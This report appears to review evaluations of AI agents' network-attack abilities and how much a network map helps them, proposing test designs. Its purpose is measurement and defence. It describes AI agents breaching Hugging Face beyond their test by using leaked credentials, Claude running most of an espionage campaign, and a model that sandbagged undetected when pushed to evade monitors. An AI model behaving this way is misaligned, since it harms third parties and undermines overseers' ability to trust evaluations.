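The institute has also attacked a system of its own. In AI Security Institute's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, its staff spent two weeks using several models to look for weaknesses in its research platform, which runs on rented cloud computers. They worked on a separate copy with the same defences and no real data. They used three approaches:

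- **Reading the source code.** A coding agent reviewed the code as a security expert would.
- **Probing the live system.** An autonomous agent started with the access of an ordinary researcher and tried to reach information that a researcher should not see.
- **Probing with a human.** A security researcher directed a model, approved each of its actions and followed up the best leads by hand.

The first approach gives the agent something close to a network map with host configurations, because the platform's builders describe its machines and permissions in code. It produced the most reports of serious weaknesses, but also the most noise. An experienced engineer found that many of the problems were less serious than the model had judged, or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate compromises, and others were problems that the code already prevented elsewhere. The approach was the quickest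 to set up but took the most human time overall, because only the most experienced engineers could sort the results.

Both kinds of live probing revealed an unexpected flaw in how the platform separates its users. An ordinary user could combine five steps to reach other people's work and data. One model found this attack for less than £150, and the whole project cost less than £1,000 in model usage. The institute's engineers understood the attack once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

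The two agents differed in more than their starting information, so the results do not show that knowing less helped. The agent that read the code could not try anything out, while the probing agent could discard an idea as soon as it failed. They also had different software and different tasks, since one had to list problems and the other had to reach protected data. To measure the value of the code, the institute would have had to run the same probing agent with and without it, which it did not do. The results do show that an agent can have a detailed description of a system and still have much work to do.

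*AEGIS* (2026) combines full information with live testing. It uses language models to create attack paths for cyber defence exercises, in which teams practise protecting a network. White-box access to the machines lets it test each exploit separately before it searches for sequences that work, and it doesn't need a list of vulnerabilities in advance. The system prepared attacks for a 2025 exercise with 46 hosts, where participants had a training experience comparable to the one they get from paths written by people. It also cut preparation from months to days. White-box access suits this purpose because organisers want a working attack quickly, but the result doesn't show whether the same models could have found those paths without it.

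### Harmless machines and a live university network

When a test contains only one machine, the agent knows that machine must be vulnerable. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) removes this clue in some scenarios by placing vulnerable machines among harmless ones. Other scenarios require the agent to attack several machines in sequence or to get past active defences. The seven models in the study struggled with the more complex scenarios, and none got past the defences.

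The difference in an agent's results between a single vulnerable machine and a mixed group roughly measures the value of knowing which machine to attack. It is inexact because the extra machines also give the agent more output to read and more chances to waste its budget. The tests used 2025 models, whose failures are little evidence of how models from late 2026 would perform.

In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested models on larger networks. An agent had to scan for machines, break into them and copy data on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 hosts each. Popular models of the time could not complete such attacks when they had to write every command themselves. The team then built Incalmo, software that turns a model's choice of a broad action, such as scanning a network or taking over a host, into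 commands. With Incalmo, models achieved at least some of the goals on nine of the ten networks, and even some smaller models achieved all the goals on five.

With Incalmo, the agent still has to discover the hosts without a map, so the improvement suggests that much of the earlier failure came from difficulty carrying out actions rather than from missing information. An experimenter who had given the original agents a map might have seen little benefit and wrongly concluded that maps have little value.

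A real network has no planted attack route and no complete list of weaknesses. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten professional testers with several AI agents on a live university network of about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnetworks. The team's own system, ARTEMIS, runs several agents in parallel and checks their findings before reporting them. It found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. About 82 per cent of its reports were valid, so roughly two of the 11 were not.

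Both the professionals and the agents knew which parts of the network they were allowed to attack, but had to find out for themselves what was there. Systematic scanning is a large part of the work on a network of 8,000 hosts, and the researchers found that AI agents were good at it, though ARTEMIS had more trouble with programs that need a mouse and a screen. A list of the hosts might therefore have helped the professionals more than ARTEMIS, but the study did not test this.

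The researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about weaknesses that people had found and it had missed. With hints, it could find them, which suggests that it was able to exploit them but had not looked in the right way. But these trials covered only weaknesses that ARTEMIS had missed, so its score without hints was zero by design, and some of the improvement might have appeared if it had tried again without hints.

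### What changes between the tests

Booz Allen, an American consulting company that ranked 18 models, made the comparison that comes closest to isolating one piece of starting information on a network. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes two tests. The agent receives an employee's stolen login in the easier test and no login in the harder one. Claude Mythos and three other models took full control of the network with the login, but only Mythos did so without it.

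For those three models, the login apparently made the difference between full control and failure. But a login provides access as well as knowledge, as the accidental foothold did in Zero Energy. It lets an agent enter a machine and look around. An agent with only a map still has to break in, so a map could have a much smaller effect.

The software around a model also made a large difference here. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th in Booz Allen's ranking, but the company then paired it with inexpensive software, and the result undermined that ranking.

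Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* also describes two tests in which a model looks for vulnerabilities in programs. In the easy test it looks for planted vulnerabilities in a small part of the code, and in the difficult one it looks for unknown vulnerabilities in a large part. A model could do better on the easy test because it is told more precisely where to look, or because planted vulnerabilities may be easier to recognise.

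| Comparison | Difference in starting information | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Booz Allen's two network tests | A stolen login or none | The agent's access to machines |
| The institute's cloud platform | Source code or an ordinary account | The task, the software and the chance to test ideas |
| *PACEbench*, one machine or a mixed group | Whether the agent knows which machine is vulnerable | The number of machines |
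| ARTEMIS with and without hints | Clues about a weakness | The hinted trials cover only earlier failures |
| Models with and without Incalmo | None intended | The actions the model can choose |
| The Last Ones and Zero Energy | No map in either | The network, its defences, the models and whether there is a planted route |

No row in the table compares an agent that has the network graph with an otherwise identical agent that lacks it. The experiments with vulnerability descriptions in the previous section came closer to changing one thing at a time, but their targets were mostly single programs. For whole networks, the results show that the strongest models of late 2026 can succeed without the graph on a small, hardened network that they can partly reach from the start. Nobody has measured how much faster they would be with the graph, or whether it would let the weaker models succeed.

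## When is it right to give the agent the map?

Suppose an agent receives a complete map of the small office, including what runs on each machine, and reaches the payroll records. This proves that a route exists and that the agent can carry out the attack, but not that an intruder without the map would have found the route. How much that matters depends on the purpose of the test and which intruders the owner is worried about.

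### Reasons to reveal it

A defender who wants to close every dangerous route has good reason to plan for an ideal attacker who knows the whole network, since defences that stop that attacker also stop one without that knowledge. A network's layout is also hard to keep secret, because employees know parts of it and an intruder who stays for months can work out the rest. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, says that AI helps attackers understand unusual configurations, so defenders can no longer rely on obscurity.

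Some intruders, such as a disloyal administrator or someone who buys access from an earlier intruder, may know the whole network graph from the beginning. An ordinary employee knows less, so a test of what a dishonest bookkeeper could do should give the agent the bookkeeper's password and the name of the file server at the start, but probably not the firewall rules.

Even an unrealistic map can be useful, because it lets developers test exploitation separately from discovery. It also saves computing time. Suppose a run takes ten hours without the map and four with it, and the developers have 100 hours of computing time. With the map, they can make 25 runs instead of 10. If the agent succeeds about half the time, the standard error of its measured success rate, √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), falls from 16 percentage points to 10. However, the success rate measured with the map is for an easier task, because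 the agent doesn't have to discover the network.

### What recent intruders knew at the start

In several recent intrusions, AI agents did most of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, a group that the company believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group attacked about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Anthropic's model Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the practical work. In one successful intrusion, Claude found the internal services and mapped the whole network by itself.

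In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents guessed that Hugging Face might have solutions to their test, then found Hugging Face users' login credentials on the public internet.

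The table compares these intruders with two groups from Anthropic's 2026 report.

| Intruder | Starting information | What it had to find out |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | The name of a target | The network's layout, services, weaknesses and logins |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | Usually a stolen login or access token | Which systems it opened and where the valuable data was |
| GTG-10007, an espionage group | A list of targets and, in later sessions, records of earlier ones | Whatever the records did not cover |
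| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | A test task and a guess about where the answers were | Credentials, weaknesses and the internal systems |

None of these intruders appears to have had a map when it first entered a network. The criminals linked to ShinyHunters often did not understand the networks they attacked. They gave the AI a stolen login and a general goal, and left it to explore. In one attack, they went from a single developer's stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a map could have saved them that much time at most.

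A map is more realistic for an intruder who builds on an earlier intrusion. Claude kept detailed records of the services and logins it found for GTG-1002, and Anthropic has evidence that the group passed its access to other teams. GTG-10007 saved stolen logins and the state of each intrusion between sessions. But such records can be wrong, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained logins that did not work. The perfect map in a test may therefore be better than anything an earlier intruder leaves behind.

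These cases are not a random sample, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones and sees only intruders who use its models. Someone who already knows a network may need less help from AI, and so may be missing from Anthropic's records. Still, the cases suggest that a stolen login and no map of the network is a more realistic starting point for AI-run intrusions than a complete map.

### What an agent with a map can skip

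An agent with the map may report attacks that nobody else would find. According to Hoffmann, Core Security's practitioners thought the ideal tool would point out the same attacks that a real attacker would attempt. Suppose a test with the map finds 20 routes, of which an outsider would find four, and the staff can close five routes a month. If they choose at random, they will on average close one of those four in the first month. A second test without the map would give them a better idea of which routes to close first.

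Exploring a network also takes time and produces unusual traffic, and either can expose an intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events in the July intrusion. Most of the agents' actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring system detected the intrusion by connecting several suspicious signals, but by then the agents had reached internal data. About two weeks earlier, a monitoring tool at OpenAI had noticed test agents scanning ports across the company's research network, which they would have had less reason to do if they had been given a map. The staff on duty decided the test could continue.

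In the case of GTG-1002, Anthropic reports that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection.

Suppose each action an intruder takes has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of alerting someone who stops the attack. An intruder who needs 100 actions has a 90 per cent chance of not being stopped (0.999¹⁰⁰), while one who needs 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A map that cuts the number of actions from 1,000 to 100 would therefore more than double the intruder's chance of finishing. In a test where nobody is watching the network, the map would not bring this benefit, and an agent without the map would look more dangerous than it is.

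Avoiding detection is also a separate skill. GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly on Irregular's network attack challenges but succeeded only 52 per cent of the time on those that tested evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. Defenders will not necessarily notice a noisier agent sooner, though. Hugging Face told Fortune that AI agents also increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

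### Four possible results

An agent can succeed or fail, with or without the map. Each of the four results supports a different conclusion.

| Result | What it suggests | What could make this wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Failure with the map | The agent would fail without it too | The agent did not do its best, or the map misled it |
| Success with the map | The agent can carry out the attack, but its ability to discover the route is unknown | The map came with other help, such as solution code |
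| Success without the map | The agent can both discover the route and carry out the attack | The agent had seen a published solution |
| Failure without the map | The agent lacked at least one of the two abilities, but not which one | The budget was too small for an agent that has both |

Failure with the map is the most useful result for showing that a model is safe, but only if the developers have elicited its best performance, for instance with suitable software, clear instructions and a large enough budget. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag undetected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. That does not show that Astra held back in ordinary tests, but it makes a failure less reassuring.

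The map can also hurt the agent's performance, just as the vulnerability descriptions seemed to steer AutoGPT away from easier weaknesses. Developers can check for this by also running the agent without the map. If it scores higher without the map, its score with the map is not an upper limit on what it can do.

A few failures also prove little. If an agent fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, because an agent with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5 per cent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). It takes 59 failures in a row to bring this limit below 5 per cent.

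An agent's success with full information occasionally reveals that it can also discover things it was not told. OpenAI built a test from 20 recently published vulnerabilities and asked Astra to exploit them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. The score alone would not have shown this, so organisers need to read the records of each attack.

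When an agent fails without the map, a second test with the map helps explain why. If the agent succeeds, discovery was probably the obstacle, because it either could not find the route or used up its budget searching. If it fails again, it has trouble with exploitation, and its ability to discover the route is still unknown.

### When a safety threshold fixes the starting information

Developers use tests like these to decide what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous hacking ability. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too.

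OpenAI's High level includes models that automate complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", but its definition doesn't specify what the model knows at the start. A separate OpenAI explanation of the level includes models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies. The person the model assists could be an insider who supplies the map, so a test that gives the model the map is appropriate for this level.

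A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

The second condition requires that the agent start with only a goal, so an agent that succeeds with a map cannot show that the model meets it. Success without a map can show this if the targets are hardened and the strategy is new. The condition does not specify how detailed the goal may be. "Get the payroll records" would surely qualify, but "get the payroll records from the file server" already tells the intruder where to look. The Zero Energy runs come close to this condition because the agents had an objective and no map, but a configuration error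 also gave them access to internal services.

To rule the condition out, developers should give the agent more help than the condition allows. If a well-elicited model keeps failing on many hardened networks even with complete maps, it is unlikely to succeed with only a goal. Failure without a map is also evidence, and it matches the condition more directly, but it leaves a smaller safety margin because the model may already be able to carry out the attack and lack only some skill at exploring, which a larger budget or better software could make up for. A few successes can show that a model has the ability, but ruling it out takes failures on many networks, since a model that fails on a few might succeed elsewhere.

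The first condition also limits what the model can be told at the start, because it cannot "identify" a vulnerability that the organisers have already named. The condition does not rule out giving the model source code. The code for many browsers and operating systems is public, so a real attacker would have it too. Company network maps are rarely public, so this argument does not justify revealing them.

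OpenAI has already had to make such a judgement. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It tightened its security controls without waiting for a firm answer. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first model to do so. Some tests in the system card gave the model more information than others.

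| Test | What the model received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | The vulnerable code, a short description of the bug and the patch | Astra scored 100% |
| Sandbox Bench | The source code and a separate environment for each challenge | Astra solved 10 of 22, GPT-5.6 Sol 1 of 22 |
| Attacks on a browser and an operating system | A goal, the source code, built copies of the software and research tools | Astra produced working attacks on both |

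Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench could not establish either condition, because the benchmark identifies the vulnerability for the agent. Astra's memory of other vulnerabilities may also have inflated the score. In one task, it failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead.

The attacks on the browser and the operating system fit the first condition much better. OpenAI's experts supervised them for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working browser attack, on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. However, the condition is about "many" systems, and these are only two. Irregular's tests cover more systems. Astra solved 86 of their 226 challenges on real software and hardware, including browsers, phones and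 cloud databases, but had no success against fully hardened targets.

Neither the browser test nor the operating system test required Astra to explore an unfamiliar network. OpenAI didn't need to test that ability to assign the Critical level, because meeting either of the level's two conditions is enough. To rule the level out, it would have needed evidence that Astra met neither condition.

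## How should a test be built when the agent must discover the network?

Evaluators have published most of the practices needed to measure how much a network map helps an agent, but no single test combines them, and a few necessary steps have no published precedent.

### The intruder determines the briefing

The organiser first chooses which intruder the test imitates, because that determines what the agent may know. In the test of its own cloud platform, the AI Security Institute chose an ordinary researcher. A researcher would know how colleagues use the platform but probably not its firewall rules, so those rules would not belong in the briefing.

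The organiser then writes down everything the agent will receive. Mamun and colleagues keep these facts in a knowledge base, which includes the foothold, facts confirmed at earlier stages and the network's naming conventions. Naming conventions are easy to overlook, but an agent that knows the office names its machines after departments can guess what the bookkeeping desktop is called before scanning anything. The list should also cover the agent's instructions and the descriptions of its tools, because the agent can learn that the file server exists from a sample command that contains its address. This last recommendation is an inference, but following it takes almost no effort.

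### Revealing one kind of knowledge at a time

The test can then use a series of conditions, each adding one kind of knowledge to the one before. The series below is for an outsider who wants the payroll records in the small office.

| Condition | What the agent receives | What it still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | The goal and the address of the company's website | Everything else |
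| Address ranges | Also the blocks of addresses the company uses | Which addresses have machines |
| Network graph | Also the four machines and which can reach which | What runs on them |
| Host configurations | Also each machine's operating system and programs | Which weaknesses are present |
| Vulnerability list | Also the weaknesses on each machine | How to carry out the attack |

The goal has to be worded the same way in every condition. If "the payroll records" became "the payroll records on the file server" in the third condition, the agent would learn the target's location along with the graph. The graph should label the machines A, B, C and D so that their names don't reveal the location either. Passwords and footholds also provide access, so they need their own comparison, like the one the institute plans between outside and inside starts.

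The network half of *AgentCyberRange* already provides part of this ladder. Unlike most tests on whole networks, it runs the same agents with and without the network graph. It consists of eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in all. At the lowest level, the agent receives only the address of an entry point. The middle level adds the layout of the internal network, and the highest adds named vulnerabilities or other details, such as where to find a leaked password. GPT-5.5 with Codex completed 31.7 per cent of the tasks at the lowest level and 46.3 per cent at the highest. Adding the layout helped several agents only a little, because they still had to match what they knew to particular machines and move through the network.

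This is probably the closest published measurement of how much a network graph helps a language model, but it may not isolate the graph's effect. The paper defines the middle level as the layout alone, yet its discussion of the results mentions hints about types of weakness at that level too. If the agents received both, the small improvement is the combined effect of the layout and the hints.

A ladder also measures each fact only in combination with the facts below it. A vulnerability list might help an agent that has only the goal far more than one that already has the configurations. To separate the effects of the four additions completely, an organiser would need to test every combination, which makes 2⁴ = 16 conditions instead of five. At 80 runs per condition and $168 per run (GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy), the full set would cost about $215,000 and the ladder $67,200.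 A sensible compromise, though this is again an inference, is to run the ladder and add one or two combinations that matter for the chosen intruder.

The agent's software has to stay the same in every condition. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) found in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* that the match between a model and its software changed results by a factor of up to 2.6 in contests where agents attack and defend at once. A difference that large could easily hide the effect of a network map. *AgentCyberRange* gives all its agents the same tools, prompts and step limits, and resets the targets after each run.

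Two further precautions are this report's inferences. The organiser should clear the agent's memory between runs, so that nothing it learned with the map carries over to a run without the map. The organiser should also alternate runs with and without the map, rather than finish one set before starting the other, because developers sometimes replace a model during testing. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November, before OpenAI had released it (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). If OpenAI had supplied a new version on the third day, a test run in blocks would have mixed the effect of the new version with the effect of the map.

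### How the map leaks

A test can accidentally reveal part of the network map to the agent. The conditions with and without the map then differ less than described, which shrinks the measured effect of having the map. An organiser might also conclude that the agent explores well even though it hardly had to explore.

| Leak | Remedy | Cost of the remedy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling host names, such as "payroll-server" | Give several machines names that would suit the target | Weakens a clue that real intruders often have | Inference |
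| A network too small to need searching | More machines, in groups separated by firewalls | Heavier infrastructure and longer runs | *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* |
| Only vulnerable machines | Harmless machines and decoys | More machines to maintain, any of which may have an accidental weakness | *AgentCyberRange* |
| Leftover setup files | Prepare all machines in the same way and search them before the test | Staff time before every new version | Inference |
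| Published solutions | New, private networks | Months of work and no ready-made human scores | *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* |
| Reused networks | A newly generated network for each run | Less coherent networks | Simon and colleagues |
| Tools that return tidy state | Unprocessed output | Failures to read the output look like failures to explore | Inference |

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk from February 2025, describes most contest challenges as a handful of containers (isolated programs that stand in for machines) on a flat network, where every container can contact every other. An agent can discover the whole network with a single port scan, so giving it a map would add almost nothing. UK AISI instead runs many virtual machines on powerful physical servers, with firewalls between groups of machines. This setup also lets it include Windows, which most contest challenges leave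 out. According to the talk, such ranges are rare partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks.

In *AgentCyberRange*, 113 of the 156 machines are decoys that play no part in the attack. Agents wasted many steps on machines without a usable weakness, a problem that would not appear in a test with only vulnerable machines. But organisers can't be sure that a decoy has no usable weakness. In the benchmark's web tasks, GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown vulnerability in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images. A similar discovery on a decoy could open an unplanned route, so someone has to read the records of successful runs.

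An organiser could also include networks with no route to the target, to test whether the agent gives up or falsely reports success. This suggestion is an inference. It is difficult to confirm that a network has no route, as experts had found no complete route through the Zero Energy network before two models found one.

Leftover files can let an agent identify the target without exploring. Installing a vulnerable program on one machine may leave behind an installation script, or a file date that differs from those on the other machines. Preparing the decoys with the same scripts as the targets removes most such differences. Earlier runs can also leave files. In *AgentCyberRange*, an agent proves that it controls a machine by placing a marker file on it. If a reset missed one of these files, the next agent would learn which machine an earlier agent had taken over.

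People who enter hacking contests often publish their solutions, so the answers may be in a model's training data, or the model may look them up during the test. CyberScoop reports that the institute's cyber tests normally allowed internet access before it tightened its controls. An organiser can block access, which makes the test somewhat less realistic, or allow it and search the records for visits to pages about the test.

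A new private network avoids the problem for a while. The institute's chief executive had expected Zero Energy to last much longer, but the Astra models solved it on their first attempt. Public contests also come with results from hundreds of human competitors, whereas the institute has to recruit people to attempt its own challenges. Irregular instead uses real software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities or prepared routes. Its challenges therefore have no designer's solution to leak, though some may be solvable with a vulnerability that is already public.

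Changing only the addresses in a reused network is a weak remedy for memorisation, because the layout stays the same, as in the six versions used by Ondřej and colleagues. Generating whole networks with a program removes more of what an agent could have memorised. However, according to the institute's talk, generators combine ready-made weaknesses and tend to lose the connections between parts of a network. In a real company, a document on one machine may describe the systems in another department, and an intruder who reads it learns part of the network's layout. A generator rarely produces such a document, so the test leaves out one of the main ways intruders discover networks.

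In Ondřej and colleagues' simulator, the agent receives lists of the networks, machines, services, data and firewall blocks it has discovered, so it doesn't have to interpret scans or remember old ones. The simulator also accepts only actions against things the agent already knows about, so the agent can't waste effort on an address with no machine. Ondřej and colleagues add that CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator, often exposes properties of the whole network in the summary it gives the agent. Unprocessed output is more realistic, but an agent may then fail because it misreads a scan. If the organiser wants to study exploration by itself, tidy lists are acceptable as long as every condition has them and the organiser reports this with the results.

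A simple check, also an inference, can detect several of these leaks at once. Before the agent's first action, the organiser shows it the names of five machines and asks which one holds the payroll. With no leak, the agent should be right about 20 per cent of the time, and the chance of it being right nine or more times in 20 trials on different networks is about 1 per cent. The check can't detect leftover files, because the agent sees them only later. For those, the organiser can look for runs in which the agent went straight to the target without scanning for it.

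### Why attempts need a price

As in the two-desktop example, a map cannot raise the success rate of an agent that has the resources to try everything. Limiting time, steps or money makes wasted attempts count against the agent. *AgentCyberRange* allows 500 steps and two hours for each network task. The agent based on GLM-5.1 took 111 minutes on average, so many of its runs probably reached the time limit before the step limit. A time limit penalises a slow model as well as a poor explorer. It is safer to record steps, time and money together, and to base the limit on the resources the chosen intruder would have.

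Detection is the more realistic price, because searching is what makes an intruder conspicuous. Suppose a network has 20 machines, two of which are honeypots, decoys that raise an alarm when anyone contacts them. An agent that knows the route avoids both. One that contacts ten machines at random avoids both with probability

(10 ÷ 20) × (9 ÷ 19) ≈ 0.24.

If any alarm ended the run, the agent without the map would fail at least 76 per cent of the time, however good it was at exploitation.

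Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that tests now probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. This dependence is a particular problem when comparing conditions, because human defenders who have watched ten attacks will be better prepared for the eleventh. In some of *AgentCyberRange*'s networks, the defender is an AI agent that reacts to repeated failed logins and noisy scans. Resetting an automated defender before every run would give each condition the same opponent, though perhaps a less capable one than a good security team.

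### Measuring the effect

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 per cent of runs with the map and 32 per cent without it. The information effect is the difference, 48 percentage points. The ratio of the two rates is 0.32 ÷ 0.80 = 0.40, so the agent keeps 40 per cent of its success rate when it has to discover what the map shows. A weaker agent with rates of 40 and 16 per cent has the same ratio but a difference of only 24 points, because it often fails even with the map.

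It is tempting to read the ratio as the share of runs in which the agent discovered the network successfully. The success rate without the map is

P(success) = P(discovery) × P(success after discovery),

so P(discovery) is 0.40 only if P(success after discovery) equals the 80 per cent that the agent achieves with the map. This requires that:

- the agent cannot succeed without discovering what the map shows
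- searching leaves it with enough budget to attack as well as it would with the map
- the networks it manages to explore are no easier to attack than the others.

The ratio of the two success rates, 0.32 ÷ 0.80 = 40 per cent, can be too low or too high as an estimate of how often the agent discovers the route. It is too low if searching uses up so much of the budget that only half of the attacks after a discovery succeed, because the agent must then have discovered the route in 0.32 ÷ 0.50 = 64 per cent of runs. It can be too high if some networks are harder than others. Suppose half of the networks are simple and half are complicated, and with the map the agent always succeeds on the simple ones and succeeds 60 per cent of the time on the complicated ones. Without the map, it finds the route in 64 per cent of runs on simple networks and never on complicated ones. The two success rates are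 still 80 and 32 per cent, but the agent discovered the route in only 32 per cent of runs.

Counting discoveries directly avoids these assumptions. The institute scores progress against predetermined checkpoints and also uses automatic graders that read each run's records. Mamun and colleagues divide their two scenarios into nine and ten steps, each with its own sign of success. An organiser who makes "found the file server" one of the steps can count discoveries instead of inferring them from the ratio.

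**How many runs?** To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each condition needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. For 80 against 60 per cent, this gives 7.84 × 0.40 ÷ 0.04 = 78.4, or about 80 runs per condition. For 80 against 32 per cent, about 13 would be enough, although the formula is only rough for such small numbers.

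The institute made 12 runs with each Astra model. With 12 runs per condition, the standard error of the difference between 80 and 60 per cent is

√(0.16 ÷ 12 + 0.24 ÷ 12) ≈ 0.18,

or 18 points. A real effect of 20 points would hardly stand out from chance. But 160 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy would cost about $27,000 and take more than 100 days on a single copy of the network, so the organiser would need many copies running at once.

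The 80 runs should be spread over several networks, because runs on a single network would show only how much a map helps on that network. In *AgentCyberRange*, the best agents took over nearly all of some networks and got no further than the entry point in others. If the effect of a map varied between networks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average effect measured on eight networks would have a standard error of at least 20 ÷ √8 ≈ 7 points, no matter how many runs the test included.

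When the agent scores 100 per cent in both conditions, the true success rates may still differ, because 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true rate of 78 per cent. If both true rates are close to 100 per cent, the remaining effect lies in cost, time and noise. Such measures can distinguish between models with perfect scores. For example, the older of the two Astra models cost about two and a half times as much per run. Noise can be measured by counting alarms, failed logins or the decoys the agent contacted.

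When some runs fail, averaging completion time over only the successful ones can mislead. Suppose an agent with the map solves five simple networks in two hours each and five complicated ones in ten hours each, for an average of six hours. Without the map, it solves only the simple ones, in four hours each, so it would appear faster without the map. *AgentCyberRange* avoids this problem by plotting the share of tasks completed against the number of steps used. Plotting this curve with and without the map would show how much extra budget makes up for the missing map, if any amount does.

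### What to disclose

A reader can judge a result only if the organiser publishes the details that affect it. The items marked as inferences have no clear precedent in the tests above.

- **The intruder.** State whom the agent imitates, its starting access and its goal, as the institute did for its cloud platform.
- **The starting information.** Print everything the agent received in each condition, word for word. *AgentCyberRange* publishes its prompt templates.
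- **The network.** Give the number of machines, how many are harmless, and whether anyone planted a route. Also say whether the network or its solution has been public (inference).
- **The agent.** Name the model version, software, tools and internet access, and say whether safeguards were on. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says plainly that its results do not reflect performance with safeguards on.
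- **The price of attempts.** Give the limits on steps, time and money, and say what happened when the agent raised an alarm.
- **Every run.** Report the number of runs and networks in each condition, including refusals and technical failures. *AgentCyberRange* left out 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue. If an agent refuses more often when the briefing names a vulnerability, leaving out refusals distorts the comparison (inference).
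- **Typical results.** Give medians as well as the best run. The "five hours" in Constantin's headline was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, about a third of its median time.
- **Mistakes.** Describe any error that gave the agent extra access or information, as the institute did with its misconfigured router.
- **The records.** Mamun and colleagues published the complete logs of their runs. Publication lets others check for leaks, but it also gives away the solution, so an organiser who wants to use the network again could show the logs to outside reviewers in private (inference).
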